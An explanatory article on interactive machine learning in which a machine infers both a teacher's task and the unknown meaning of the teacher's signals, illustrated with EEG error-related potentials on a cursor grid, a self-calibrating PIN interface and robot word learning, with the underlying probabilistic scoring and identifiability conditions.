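# Learning a task from a teacher whose signals have no agreed meaning

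## Teaching a machine that does not know what the signals mean

In interactive machine learning, a person teaches a machine a task while the machine attempts it. The person may approve or disapprove of what the machine does, or tell it what to do next. Designers nearly always decide in advance what these signals mean, for example by assigning one button to yes and another to no, or by fixing a list of spoken commands. In a smaller line of research, the machine is given neither the task nor the meaning of the signals, and has to infer both from the same interaction.

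In a typical experiment, a person watches a cursor on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, one of which is the target. Every three seconds or so the cursor jumps to a neighbouring cell, and the person silently judges the jump as correct if it brings the cursor closer to the target and wrong if it does not. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. The computer that moves the cursor has only these recordings and a list of its own moves. Nobody has told it which of the 25 cells is the target, or what this person's response to a correct move looks like. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) reports this experiment with eight volunteers.

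### Why the problem is circular

Either half of the problem would be manageable alone. If the computer knew the target, it could label each recording as a response to a correct or an incorrect move. For example, if the target is on the left edge and the cursor moves left, the recording that follows must be a response to a correct move. A few hundred labelled recordings are enough to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart.

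Now suppose the computer has such a classifier but does not know the target. It can then test each candidate target $t$ against the recordings. After taking action $a$ in position $s$ and receiving signal $e$, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$p(t \mid e, s, a) \propto p(t)\sum_{l} p(e \mid l)\; p(l \mid s, a, t)$$

Here $l$ runs over the two meanings, "correct" and "wrong". The factor $p(l \mid s,a,t)$ comes from the task and depends on whether the move would have been correct if $t$ were the target. The factor $p(e \mid l)$ comes from the classifier and is the probability of this recording given that the person meant $l$. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time and there are two candidate targets, one at each end of a row. The cursor moves left and the classifier outputs "correct". That output has probability 0.8 if the target is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right,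 so the odds in favour of the left quadruple. Three such outputs turn even odds into 64 to 1.

In the actual experiment, the computer has neither the classifier nor the target. It needs labelled signals to train the classifier, the target to label the signals, and the classifier to find the target.

*The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) presents a puzzle with the same circular problem but no brain recordings. A user has a four-digit code in mind. A screen colours some digits yellow and others grey, and the user presses a yellow button if the current digit of the code is yellow and a grey button if it is grey. After a few rounds of elimination, one digit is left. In a harder version, the buttons have no colours, and the user decides privately which of them stand for yellow. Plain elimination now fails, because each press rules out either the yellow digits or the grey ones and an onlooker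 cannot tell which. On his web page *An intriguing AI paradigm*, Grizou compares this to learning chess from a French speaker without knowing either chess or French. He notes that the usual remedy is to hold one of the two unknowns fixed for a while, which engineers call calibration.

### The terms

A *state* is the machine's situation, which on the grid is the cell the cursor occupies. An *action* is something the machine can do in a state. The cursor has five actions: it can step up, down, left or right, or display concentric circles to show that it has reached the goal. The *task* is what the teacher wants done, here reaching one particular cell. Formally, it is a reward function that is positive for the target cell and zero for all others. From the task the machine can compute a *policy*, which gives the best action in each state for that task.

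Each target has its own policy, but Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues point out in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* that the policies for two neighbouring cells are almost identical. Most moves would get the same verdict under either target, so the machine needs many moves to tell the two targets apart, even when it can read the verdicts well.

A *signal* is the raw observation the teacher produces. It may be a word, a gesture or a button press. In the grid experiment, it is a list of 57 numbers that summarises the voltage at three electrodes from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the cursor moves. The *meaning*, or *label*, is what the teacher intends by the signal. A *decoder* is a learned function that turns signals into meanings, such as the classifier above. *Calibration* is a session before use in which experimenters collect signals whose meanings they already know and train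 the decoder on them. *Self-calibration* is learning the decoder during use, from signals whose meanings nobody has supplied.

A teacher's signals can carry two kinds of meaning. A verdict ("correct", "wrong") evaluates what the machine has just done, so its content depends on both the action and the task. Guidance ("left", "up") specifies what the machine should do next and doesn't depend on what it just did. Grizou's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames* (2014), covers both. Guidance carries more information per signal, but the machine has to learn more meanings, and each meaning needs its own examples. Grizou and his co-workers therefore used only the two verdicts when the signals came from the brain.

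With buttons or speech, a designer could avoid the difficulty by prescribing the vocabulary. The argument against doing so is convenience. *Robot Learning from Unlabelled Teaching Signals* gives the example of robots in homes and schools, whose users may differ in their language, choice of words and interjections. This argument is fairly weak, since most people can learn to press a green button, and Grizou and his co-workers left open whether users want to choose their own signals at all. The argument against prescribing signals is much stronger for brain signals, because nobody can choose how their brain responds to a mistake.

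### Brain responses as teaching signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings are noisy, so researchers who want to see the brain's typical response to an event average over many repetitions. But a device that has to react to every move has only a single stretch of recording to use each time.

An *error-related potential* (ErrP) is an EEG response that appears when a person sees an action they judge to be wrong. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) traces the finding to the early 1990s, when experimenters noticed a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the scalp about 50 to 100 milliseconds after people made mistakes in a fast choice task. Later work found similar responses in people who watched another person or a machine make the error. When an interface misreads its user's command,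 the average response to wrong outcomes minus the average response to correct ones has a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative peak at about 250 and another large positive peak at about 320.

These times vary between studies. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, list seven kinds of ErrP according to what went wrong. Interface researchers most often use the "observation error", which arises when a person watches a device err without controlling it. In one cursor study it had peaks at 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds. In studies where people watched a robot arm, the reviewers found only a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400. They looked for a fixed set of peaks for each kind of ErrP but did not find one. So a manufacturer cannot simply program the device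 to recognise "wrong" by a fixed signal shape.

ErrPs might reflect rarity rather than error, since in most experiments the device errs on only about a fifth of its moves, and unusual events provoke responses of their own. Two studies reviewed by Chavarriaga and colleagues raised the error rate to 40% and 50%. The ErrPs became smaller but kept their shape, which suggests that rarity explains only part of the response. In the studies the review covers, decoders reading one response at a time often reach an accuracy between 70% and 80%. As the odds calculation above shows, this can be enough, because the decoder's mistakes average out over repeated moves if it is right more often than not.

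The *P300* is an EEG response to a rare stimulus that the person is attending to, named after a positive peak roughly 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Its best-known use is the brain-controlled speller, in which groups of letters flash on a screen while the user concentrates on one letter. Flashes that include this letter evoke a P300, and the others do not. The signals mean "this is my letter" and "this is not", rather than "correct" and "wrong". The speller has an advantage over the grid because the designer knows beforehand that one flash in six should evoke a P300, whereas nobody can say in advance what share of the cursor's moves will be wrong.

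### What calibration costs

To calibrate an ErrP decoder, experimenters choose the task themselves. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues had each of twelve volunteers watch about 350 movements of a device towards a target that the experimenters had chosen. They deliberately made the device move the wrong way 20% of the time. Because they knew which moves were wrong, they knew the label of every recording. This training phase took 25 minutes on average and 45 at most. Grizou and colleagues report 30 to 40 minutes for earlier ErrP experiments.

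The session is hard to shorten because, at an error rate of 20%, even 350 movements give the decoder only about 70 examples from which to learn the response to an error. The user gets no useful work done during the session. The procedure also depends on the user judging the moves as instructed, because a lapse of attention puts a false label into the training data.

These figures date from 2014 and 2015, and newer equipment and methods may have shortened the session since. But in 2022, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues still named systems without long calibration phases as a goal for future work.

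Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues argue that a single half-hour of calibration does not produce a decoder that works for life. A person's brain signals drift over time and change with the task, they write, and signals also differ from one person to the next. That is a fair description of brain interfaces in general, but the evidence for ErrPs is more mixed. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite two studies in which ErrP decoders worked as well several months after calibration as they had at the start. They also describe a study of six people across three tasks of increasing complexity, in which the timing of the peaks shifted while their size and general shape stayed the same. In the robot experiments of Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, volunteers whose decoders had been trained only with targets above and below steered the robots to targets on the left and right without retraining.

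So the initial calibration session is a stronger reason than drift to remove ErrP calibration. Each new user needs one, and each new kind of task may need one too. Researchers have shortened the session by using recordings from other people or adapting a decoder from an earlier task, but these methods do not eliminate it.

### The first attempts to do without

Work on learning the task and the meaning of the signals together began in robotics. *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a goal from the behaviour or instructions of someone pursuing it. The simulated teacher's signals were noisy, and the robot knew only some of the words and did not know whether a signal was a verdict or an instruction. In the scenario that Lopes presents in the slides for a talk, *Active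 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the robot must find out which object to pick up and where to take it. The teacher has eight symbols that the robot already understands and eight that it does not. The robot uses the known symbols to infer a likely task and style of teaching, and then uses these to infer what the new words mean. If the task calls for grasping object 1 when the teacher says "AgarraVer", then "AgarraVer" probably means "grasp object 1".

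People sometimes face the full problem too. In *Bottom-Up Learning of Feedback in a Categorization Task* (Griffiths, Nolfi and colleagues, 2012), tutors and learners were in separate rooms. The learners had to find out how to handle sixteen objects that fell into four categories, and the tutors could communicate with them only through six symbols on a screen, with no assigned meaning. Five tutors and twenty participants took part. The researchers classified and counted the kinds of instruction the tutors gave but did not set out to measure how well the learners did, so we can learn about teaching from the study, but little about whether people solve the problem reliably.

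In 2013, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer removed the known signs. Their robot's teacher could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for wrong. They assumed instead that the teacher pursues one goal and uses each signal consistently. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) approached a related problem through learning theory. Its learner receives a feedback vector after each action but never an explicit reward.

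### Reading the signals backwards

The worst mistake such a learner can make is to tell the two kinds of signal apart but swap their meanings. In the earlier example of a row with a possible target at each end, a teacher who wants the right end produces one kind of signal for moves right and another for moves left. A machine that takes the first kind to mean "correct" concludes that the target is on the right, while one that takes it to mean "wrong" concludes that the target is on the left, and the signals fit both conclusions equally well. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues warn of this problem in symmetric environments.

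When a decoder is reversed, the better it separates the two responses, the faster the machine settles on the wrong target. At 80% accuracy, each reading that should multiply the odds of the true target by four divides them by four instead, and at 95% it divides them by nineteen. Systems that learn by trial and error have the same problem. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe them as converting each detected ErrP into a negative reward, which makes the preceding action less likely in future. If the readings are reversed, the device learns to avoid the actions the teacher approves of.

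The mistake can also affect later tasks. Once the cursor in the grid experiment has settled on a target, the computer labels all its past recordings on the assumption that this target is correct, and uses them to interpret the next round of teaching. The computer receives no score that would reveal the error, and only the person watching can see that the cursor has stopped in the wrong cell.

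## Testing each possible task by the labels it implies

To learn the task without knowing what the signals mean, the machine supposes that the teacher has one possible task in mind and works out whether each past signal would then have meant "correct" or "wrong". These meanings are the *implied labels* of that *task hypothesis*. The machine then checks whether signals with the same implied label resemble one another and differ from those with the other label. They do if the hypothesis is right, whereas a wrong hypothesis puts some signals in the wrong group and makes the groups less distinct. The machine repeats this for every task on its list and chooses the one with the most coherent labels.

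The winning hypothesis also gives the signals' meanings, because its labels can be used to train a decoder. The method requires no signals of known meaning, but it does require a finite list of tasks that includes the true one and a teacher who uses signals consistently.

### Four digits and two buttons

A simplified version of the PIN puzzle shows how this works. The user has one of four digits in mind, A, B, C or D. In each round the screen shows two of the digits in yellow and two in grey, and the user presses one of two unmarked buttons to state the colour of their digit. Suppose the user wants A and has privately decided that the left button means yellow and the right means grey.

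A and B are yellow in round 1, A and C in round 2, and A and D in round 3. The user responds by pressing left each time. The table lists what the left button would have meant in each round for each digit the user might have wanted.

| Digit wanted | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| B | yellow | grey | grey |
| C | grey | yellow | grey |
| D | grey | grey | yellow |

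If the user wanted B, the left button would have meant yellow in round 1 and grey in round 2. A button has only one meaning, so B is ruled out, and C is ruled out for the same reason. After round 2, two possibilities remain: the user wants A and left means yellow, or the user wants D and left means grey. Round 3 separates them because A and D now have the same colour. If the user wanted D, the left button would now mean yellow after meaning grey twice, so D is ruled out too.

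With coloured buttons, two rounds would have been enough. The first press would have left A and B, and the second only A. Without colours, a third round is needed because four digits and two possible meanings for the left button make eight combinations, and each press halves them. Someone who knows the colours starts with only four combinations.

Unmarked buttons also change which rounds are useful. A round in which A and D share a colour cannot separate them when the buttons are coloured, but when the buttons are unmarked and A and D have already had opposite colours, only such a round can. If the screen had kept giving A and D opposite colours, they would have stayed tied, as some pairs of tasks do outside the puzzle.

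### The real PIN interface

*IFTT-PIN* (Grizou, 2022) describes the full version, which adds self-calibration to a PIN-entry method that Roth and co-workers published in 2004 to protect against people looking over the user's shoulder. Each round shows five of the ten digits in yellow and five in grey. Below them are nine black buttons, and the user may assign either colour to each, as long as both colours are used. This leaves $2^9 - 2 = 510$ possible colour patterns.

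The elimination rule is the one from the table. Let $b_i$ be the button that the user presses in round $i$, and $c_i(d)$ the colour of digit $d$ in that round. After $N$ rounds, the interface forms a set of colours for each digit $d$ and each button $b$:

$$C_N(d,b) = \{\, c_i(d) : b_i = b,\ i \le N \,\}$$

A digit remains possible as long as none of its nine sets contains both colours. When only one digit is left, the interface enters it and displays the colours of the buttons the user has pressed.

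Grizou illustrates the rule with an example that shows only the digits 0 to 3, in which the user wants 3. After four clicks, the user has pressed the middle button twice, which rules out 0 and 2. The remaining digits, 1 and 3, imply opposite colours for the middle button. By the eighth click, a user who wanted 1 would have to have used the top-left button for both yellow and grey, so only 3 is left.

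With coloured buttons, identifying a digit takes three or four clicks, because each click roughly halves the number of candidates, starting from ten. With black buttons, the first click on any button eliminates nothing, because a contradiction takes two clicks on the same button. A user could press each of the nine buttons once without ruling out any digit. The number of extra clicks needed when the colours are unknown therefore depends largely on how many different buttons the user chooses to press.

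*IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues, 2024) tested the interface with 24 people. Entering a four-digit PIN took about 38 seconds on average with nine black buttons and about 24 seconds with two coloured ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of self-calibration, because the buttons differed in number as well as colour.

Anyone who can see the screen and the button presses has the same information as the algorithm and could run the same test. McConkey and colleagues asked participants to recover PINs from a video that they could pause and rewind. Most of those who made progress worked out the consistency test for themselves. They listed the digits in each colour group at every click, waited until the person in the video pressed a button for the second time, and looked for a digit that had kept its colour. Only two participants recovered any digits in the five minutes allowed,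 so seven people came back for an hour-long session, in which they averaged 0.12 digits per minute. With coloured buttons, the rate was about one digit per minute.

### Signals that never repeat exactly

The rule for buttons works only if the machine can tell when the user presses the same button again. No two gestures or brain responses are identical, so the machine needs a looser test of whether these signals belong together.

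*Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (Grizou, 2022) replaces the buttons with a blank square. The user privately decides which areas of the square mean yellow and which mean grey, and answers each round by clicking in the right area. For each of the ten digits, the interface labels every click with the colour it would mean if the user wanted that digit. This produces ten datasets with identical points and different labels.

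The interface then trains a classifier on each dataset. The classifier is a support vector machine with a radial basis kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between the two colours. The interface scores it by cross-validation, holding back some of the points, training on the others, and counting how often the classifier correctly predicts the colours of the held-back points. If it predicts well, a fairly simple colour map can account for the labels. Grizou estimates that the first digit takes between 10 and 20 clicks.

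This test makes a stronger assumption than the one for buttons, because it treats users as consistent only if their clicks fit a map that the classifier can easily learn. A user who divided the square into a fine chequerboard and always stuck to it would be perfectly consistent, but would score badly because the classifier favours smooth boundaries. The test is also uninformative when there are few clicks, because a classifier can find a simple map for almost any labelling of four or five points.

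Grizou gives two cases in which the more obvious approach, sorting the signals into two clusters and then finding out which one means yellow, fails. In one, all the clicks form a single cloud in the middle of the square and the user's boundary runs diagonally through it, so there are no two clusters to find. In the other, the clicks form one cloud on the left and another on the right, but the user's yellow area is the top half and the grey area is the bottom half. A clustering algorithm would easily find the two clouds but would be wrong about the meaning of both. More data would not help in either case. Testing the implied labels can work in both cases, because one of the ten datasets has the right colours and a classifier can separate them whether or not there is a gap between the groups.

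In two further versions, the user answers with sketches or sounds. With sounds, the user may say "banana" for yellow and "chocolate" for grey, or clap for one and snap their fingers for the other. The interface describes each sketch by 17 numbers, such as the positions where the stroke starts and ends and the share of the drawing in each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. It makes each sound recording exactly three seconds long and cuts it into 21 overlapping one-second pieces. An existing neural network, trained to recognise everyday noises, turns each piece into 128 numbers. UMAP, an algorithm that places similar items near one another on a flat map, then reduces each sketch or sound to a point on a square, and the procedure continues as before.

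Compressing a sound this far loses a lot of information. Grizou does it to keep the number of rounds small, and he calls the treatment of sounds a hack. He presents these versions as demonstrations rather than experiments, so they show that the method can work with such signals, but not how often it does.

### A score for noisy signals

On the grid, the teacher sometimes errs and the two kinds of brain response overlap heavily. Grizou and colleagues therefore replaced classification accuracy with a score based on probabilities.

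They start from the Bayesian update for a machine that already has a decoder. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the decoder and $D_M$ for the record of the first $M$ moves, each with its state $s_i$, action $a_i$ and signal $e_i$. Repeating the update after every move gives

$$p(t \mid D_M, \theta) \propto p(t)\prod_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{l} p(e_i \mid l, \theta)\; p(l \mid s_i, a_i, t)$$

The last factor allows for mistakes by the teacher. If $a_i$ is the best action for task $t$, the label "correct" has probability 0.9 and "wrong" has probability 0.1. For any other action, these probabilities are reversed.

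If $\theta$ is unknown, we could try to compute a joint probability for every combination of task and decoder, but this has no closed form, even if both classes of signal follow normal distributions. Each signal could have either meaning, so each factor in the product is a sum of two terms. Multiplying out $M$ factors gives $2^M$ terms, one for each way of labelling the whole record. After 30 signals, each task has more than a billion terms.

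One could instead look for the single pair of task and decoder that makes the record most probable. Grizou and colleagues expect this to fail in some settings because neighbouring targets share most of their labels, so the fits differ little. Also, if the two kinds of signal overlap, decoders fitted to different labellings are similar. More generally, judging a decoder by the signals it was fitted to can be misleading. With 30 features and 31 signals, a flat boundary can separate the signals under practically any labelling without error, so a false task can appear to fit perfectly.

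Another option is to average over all possible decoders instead of choosing the best one:

$$p(D_M \mid t) = \int p(D_M \mid t, \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

This quantity is called the marginal likelihood. If one treats the implied labels as certain and the classes as normal distributions, the integral has an exact solution. But according to Grizou and colleagues, the solution depends on the data only through the trace of each class, which is the sum of its features' variances. On artificial signals and EEG, the traces were not enough to identify the right target when the classes overlapped.

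To see why, suppose there are 30 features, each with a variance of 1 within its class, and the classes differ along one direction enough for an ideal classifier to be right 80% of the time. With the true labels, each class's covariance matrix has a trace of 30. With random labels, the trace rises only to about 30.7, because mixing the classes adds variance along just one of the 30 directions. The labels implied by a neighbouring target are mostly right, so they change the trace even less.

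### Predicting each signal from the others

The score that Grizou and colleagues settled on asks how well the labels of a task let a decoder predict signals it has not seen. It leaves out one signal at a time:

$$P(D_M \mid t) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{l_c}\sum_{l} p(e_i \mid l_c, \theta_{-i})\; p(l_c \mid l, \theta_{-i})\; p(l \mid s_i, a_i, t)$$

To compute the factor for signal $i$, the machine labels all the signals except signal $i$ as task $t$ implies and fits a decoder, $\theta_{-i}$, to them. The term $p(l \mid s_i, a_i, t)$ is the probability of label $l$ for signal $i$ under task $t$, allowing for the teacher's mistakes. The term $p(e_i \mid l_c, \theta_{-i})$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the signal under label $l_c$. The term $p(l_c \mid l, \theta_{-i})$ is the probability that the decoder outputs $l_c$ for a signal whose implied label is $l$. The machine gets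 this last term from the decoder's confusion matrix, a table of how often the decoder mistakes each label for the other.

The product is a *pseudo-likelihood*, not a proper joint probability, because every signal helps to predict all the others. We can still use it to compare tasks.

Correcting by the confusion matrix limits how much an unreliable decoder can contribute. Suppose the teacher makes no mistakes and a signal can fall only on the left or the right of a scale. It falls on the right 80% of the time when the teacher means "correct" and on the left 80% of the time when the teacher means "wrong". For the true task, the decoder learns this pattern, and its confusion matrix shows an accuracy of 80% and an error rate of 20%. A signal on the expected side then scores $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, instead of 0.8 without the correction. A signal on the unexpected side scores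 0.32 instead of 0.2.

Now take a task whose implied labels have nothing to do with the real meanings. Its decoder finds both sides equally common under both labels, and every signal scores 0.5. If 24 out of 30 signals fall on the expected side, the true task beats this one by

$$\frac{0.68^{24} \times 0.32^{6}}{0.5^{30}} \approx 110$$

to 1. Without the correction, the odds would be over 300 to 1. So the correction gives up some evidence when the decoder is sound. In return, it protects against decoders that are very confident on thin data. With an 80–20 confusion matrix, one signal can favour one label over the other by at most 4 to 1, however extreme the probabilities that the decoder assigns.

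The real signals have many features, and the decoder describes each class by a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance. With 30 features, the covariance of a single class has 465 separate entries, which a few dozen signals cannot pin down. Grizou and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They pull the estimated covariance halfway towards a simpler shape, a technique known as shrinkage. And they average over the means and covariances that the signals leave open, which turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution:

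$$p(e \mid l, \theta) = t_{\,n-d}\!\left(e \;\middle|\; \mu_l,\ \frac{n+1}{n(n-d)}\,\Sigma_l\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of signals, $d$ the number of features, and $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the estimated mean and spread of class $l$. The subscript $n-d$ gives the degrees of freedom. When there are few of them, the distribution has heavy tails and gives more probability to signals far from the mean. The machine starts scoring after $d + 10$ signals, with ten degrees of freedom. In one dimension, a signal four units from the mean is then about 15 times as probable as under a normal distribution of the same scale, so a single odd signal lowers the true task's score much less. As signals accumulate, the distribution approaches the normal one.

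The waiting period is a drawback when signals have many features. With 30 features, the machine has to make 40 moves before it can compare any targets.

### When to stop

The machine compares each task with each of its rivals and keeps the worst result:

$$W^{t} = \min_{x \neq t}\ \frac{P(D_M \mid t)}{P(D_M \mid t) + P(D_M \mid x)}$$

The method accepts task $t$ as soon as $W^t$ exceeds a threshold, which Grizou and colleagues set at 0.9. At that threshold, a task's score must be more than nine times that of the next-best task. How long this takes depends on how clear the signals are and how similar the tasks are, whereas the length of a calibration session must be fixed in advance.

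$W^t$ can reach 0.9 even when the leading target's probability is well below 90%. Suppose each of the 24 rivals on the grid has a tenth of the leader's score. Then $W^t$ is 0.91 and the machine stops. But if all 25 targets were equally likely at the start, and the scores are treated as true likelihoods, the leader's probability is only $1/(1 + 24 \times 0.1)$, or about 29%. This is an extreme case, since distant targets usually fall far behind before the last close rival does. But with a longer list of similar tasks, the same threshold would offer less protection against stopping on the wrong one.

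In simulations on the 5 by 5 grid, Grizou and colleagues generated artificial signals with 2, 5, 10 or 30 features and varied how well a fully trained classifier could separate them. They ran each simulation 100 times, and the machine got the first target wrong only nine times across all the experiments with artificial signals. Its speed depended heavily on how separable the signals were and little on the number of features. When a trained classifier would have been right less than 60% of the time, the machine did not reach the threshold within 500 moves. This is better than choosing a wrong target, because an undecided machine can keep collecting signals.

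These simulations were a favourable test because the artificial signals came from normal distributions, as the decoder assumes, and their properties never changed during a run. Neither condition is guaranteed for recorded EEG, but the method worked there too.

### Using the labels again

Once the machine has accepted a task, it can infer what the teacher must have meant by each past signal. In the PIN interface, the colours of the buttons pressed so far are then known. When the user enters the next digit, one click on any of these buttons can eliminate half of the candidates. Buttons that the user has not pressed stay black, and the interface continues to test them for contradictions.

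Grizou points out that ordinary elimination with coloured buttons is a special case of the consistency test. If the left button is known to be yellow and the user presses it while the digit 1 is grey, the button would have to mean both yellow and grey for the user to want 1, so the test eliminates 1. The same algorithm can therefore run from the first click to the last, and only the number of labels the hypotheses share changes.

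For continuous signals, the machine copies the accepted task's labels into the datasets of all the hypotheses, so every hypothesis then has the same decoder. New signals get different labels under different hypotheses, and the decoders diverge until one is again clearly the most coherent.

A simpler procedure would be to train one decoder after the first task and then use it unchanged. In Grizou's example, a simulated user enters the code 2020 by clicking on a blank square. For the first digit, the user clicks on the left for yellow and in the middle for grey. A decoder trained on these clicks would label the right side grey too, because it is next to the middle. But for the second digit, the user clicks on the right for yellow instead. A fixed decoder would misclassify each of these clicks and probably enter the wrong digit. With copied labels, the right side could still mean either colour,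 since no earlier click lies there. Five more clicks were enough to identify the 0 and correct the map.

The shared labels make each later task easier. By the fourth digit in the example, all ten hypotheses had 28 labelled points in common. If the user now clicks in the middle of a group of grey points, the five digits currently yellow imply a yellow point surrounded by grey ones, so they are eliminated almost at once. After enough digits, the interface behaves like one calibrated beforehand, and the limit is again three or four clicks per digit.

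The grid simulations show the same gain. With signals that a trained classifier could separate more than 90% of the time, the machine reached over 30 targets on average in 500 moves, or fewer than 17 moves per target, including travel to the target. For signals with 30 features, the first target alone takes at least 40 moves.

### Spoken words as verdicts or guidance

The method grew out of a robot experiment by Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013), described in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*. The robot had to learn a pick-and-place task, in which it moves objects to where the teacher wants them. The teacher spoke words the robot had never heard. Depending on the form of teaching, these words gave either feedback, meaning "good" or "bad", or guidance, such as "go left" or "go right".

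Implied labels work for both verdicts and guidance. The machine labels verdicts as it does on the grid, and it labels guidance with the best next action under the hypothesised task. For example, if the robot is holding an object and the hypothesis is that the object belongs on the far left, the next word is labelled "go left". If the hypothesis is true, the recordings labelled "go left" should all sound like the same word. If the object belongs on the right, the same label will cover several different words.

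Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer worked in the framework of inverse reinforcement learning and report computational results in which the robot could learn the meaning of unknown and noisy instructions. The thesis that grew out of this work, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, adds that the robot learned the task at the same time and could use what it had learned about the signals to learn new tasks faster. The 2013 version handled later tasks with a separate set of equations and a single fixed decoder, so it had the weakness illustrated by the code 2020 example. Grizou and colleagues removed this weakness a year later by copying the labels instead.

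## When the task and the meanings can be told apart

Testing implied labels identifies the true task only if every false task eventually produces incoherent labels. Some false tasks never do, however many signals the machine collects. Others do only if the machine makes the right moves. If the teacher makes no mistakes and has one signal for each meaning, we can work out exactly which false tasks the test can't rule out.

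### One agreement and one disagreement

Suppose the teacher gives verdicts with two signals, A and B. One of them means "correct" and the other "wrong", but the machine does not know which. Write $\ell_t(s,a)$ for the label that task $t$ implies for action $a$ in state $s$, with $+1$ for "correct" and $-1$ for "wrong". Write the signals as numbers too, with $e = +1$ for A and $e = -1$ for B. The teacher's code is then a single number $c$, which is $+1$ if A means "correct" and $-1$ if A means "wrong". If the true task is $t^*$, the signal after move $i$ is

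$$e_i = c\,\ell_{t^*}(s_i,a_i)$$

A rival task $t'$ fits the record if some code $c'$ gives the same signals, so that $e_i = c'\,\ell_{t'}(s_i,a_i)$ for every move. All these numbers are $+1$ or $-1$, so we can combine the two equations into

$$\ell_{t^*}(s_i,a_i)\;\ell_{t'}(s_i,a_i) = c\,c' \quad \text{for every } i$$

The left side is $+1$ when the two tasks imply the same label for a move and $-1$ when they imply different labels. The right side is the same for every move, so the machine can rule out the rival task only after seeing at least one move on which the tasks agree and at least one on which they disagree.

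A machine given the code would need only the disagreement. The agreement is necessary when the code is unknown because swapping "correct" and "wrong" in both the code and the labels leaves every signal the same, since $(-c)(-\ell) = c\,\ell$.

The machine has to meet this condition for every rival, but one move can be an agreement with some rivals and a disagreement with others. In each round of the PIN interface, for example, 20 of the 45 pairs of digits share a colour and 25 do not. If the interface chose the colours at random and had only two buttons, a given false digit would survive five rounds with probability $(4/9)^5 + (5/9)^5$, or about 7%. Grizou's interface leaves less to chance by choosing the colours so that no two digits keep matching.

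Some pairs of tasks never meet the condition, whatever the machine does. If two tasks imply the same label for every possible move, confusing them does no harm, because the teacher would approve of the same behaviour either way. If they imply opposite labels for every move, a machine that confuses them does the opposite of what the teacher wants.

Opposite corners of the grid are mirror images as long as the cursor only takes steps, because any step towards the top-left corner is a step away from the bottom-right one. No other kind of pair on the 5 by 5 grid has this problem. For example, if the two possible targets are the top-left corner and the cell just left of the bottom-right corner, a step from that cell into the bottom-right corner leads away from both, so it is wrong whichever cell is the target.

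### The T-shaped world

Grizou and colleagues illustrate the condition with a simulated T-shaped world of seven cells. The teacher wants the machine to reach the left end of the top bar. The machine knows only that the goal is one of the bar's two ends. After each move it receives a signal with two features, which we can plot as a point. The points form two clusters, A for "correct" and B for "wrong", but the machine does not know what the clusters mean.

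| Move | Signal | Label if the goal is the left end | Label if the goal is the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | A | correct | wrong |
| Right along the bar | B | wrong | correct |
| Up the trunk | A | correct | correct |
| Down the trunk | B | wrong | wrong |

If the machine only moves left and right along the bar, it ends up with two opposite readings. Either the goal is the left end and A means "correct", or the goal is the right end and A means "wrong". Both readings are coherent, and more moves along the bar would not rule out either one.

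If the machine only moves up and down the trunk, it learns the code but nothing about the goal. Both goals require it to go up, so A must mean "correct" under either.

Moves on both the bar and the trunk settle the question, because if the goal were the right end, A would have to mean "wrong" on the bar and "correct" on the trunk. With noiseless signals, one move on each part is enough. With real signals, the clusters overlap, so the machine needs several moves on each part.

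The machine can use the trunk for calibration, learning the code there before it knows anything about the goal. Most worlds have no such place. Grizou and colleagues point out that no move on the 5 by 5 grid has the same label for all 25 targets, so on that grid the machine has to learn the code and the task at the same time.

### When several signals share a meaning

The condition becomes stricter if the teacher may use more than one signal for the same meaning. Suppose the machine in the T-shaped world moves right along the bar and receives B, then moves up the trunk and receives A. If the goal were the right end, both moves would be correct. With one signal per meaning, the right end is ruled out, because A and B cannot both mean "correct". But if the teacher might say either "yes" or "good" for a correct move, A and B could both mean "correct", and the right end remains possible.

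To rule out a rival task in this setting, the machine needs to receive the same signal at least twice, once when the rival task and the true task agree and once when they disagree. The signal has two meanings under the rival task only if both happen.

A teacher can prevent this from ever happening. Grizou shows how with four of the nine buttons in the PIN interface. The user watches the colours of the digits 0 and 1 and chooses the button accordingly:

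| Colour of 0 | Colour of 1 | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | yellow | first |
| yellow | grey | second |
| grey | yellow | third |
| grey | grey | fourth |

If the user wants 0, the first two buttons mean yellow and the last two mean grey. If the user wants 1, the first and third buttons mean yellow and the others mean grey. Neither reading gives any button two meanings, so in Grizou's demonstration the interface still could not choose between 0 and 1 after 36 clicks. The user can cause the same tie on the blank square by dividing it into four areas, and in the demonstration that tie lasted for more than 50 clicks.

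Grizou thinks users are very unlikely to do this by accident, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose a user who wants 0 has two buttons for each colour and picks between them at random. If each combination in the table comes up three times in twelve rounds, the chance that 1 is not ruled out is $(2/2^6)^2$, or about one in a thousand.

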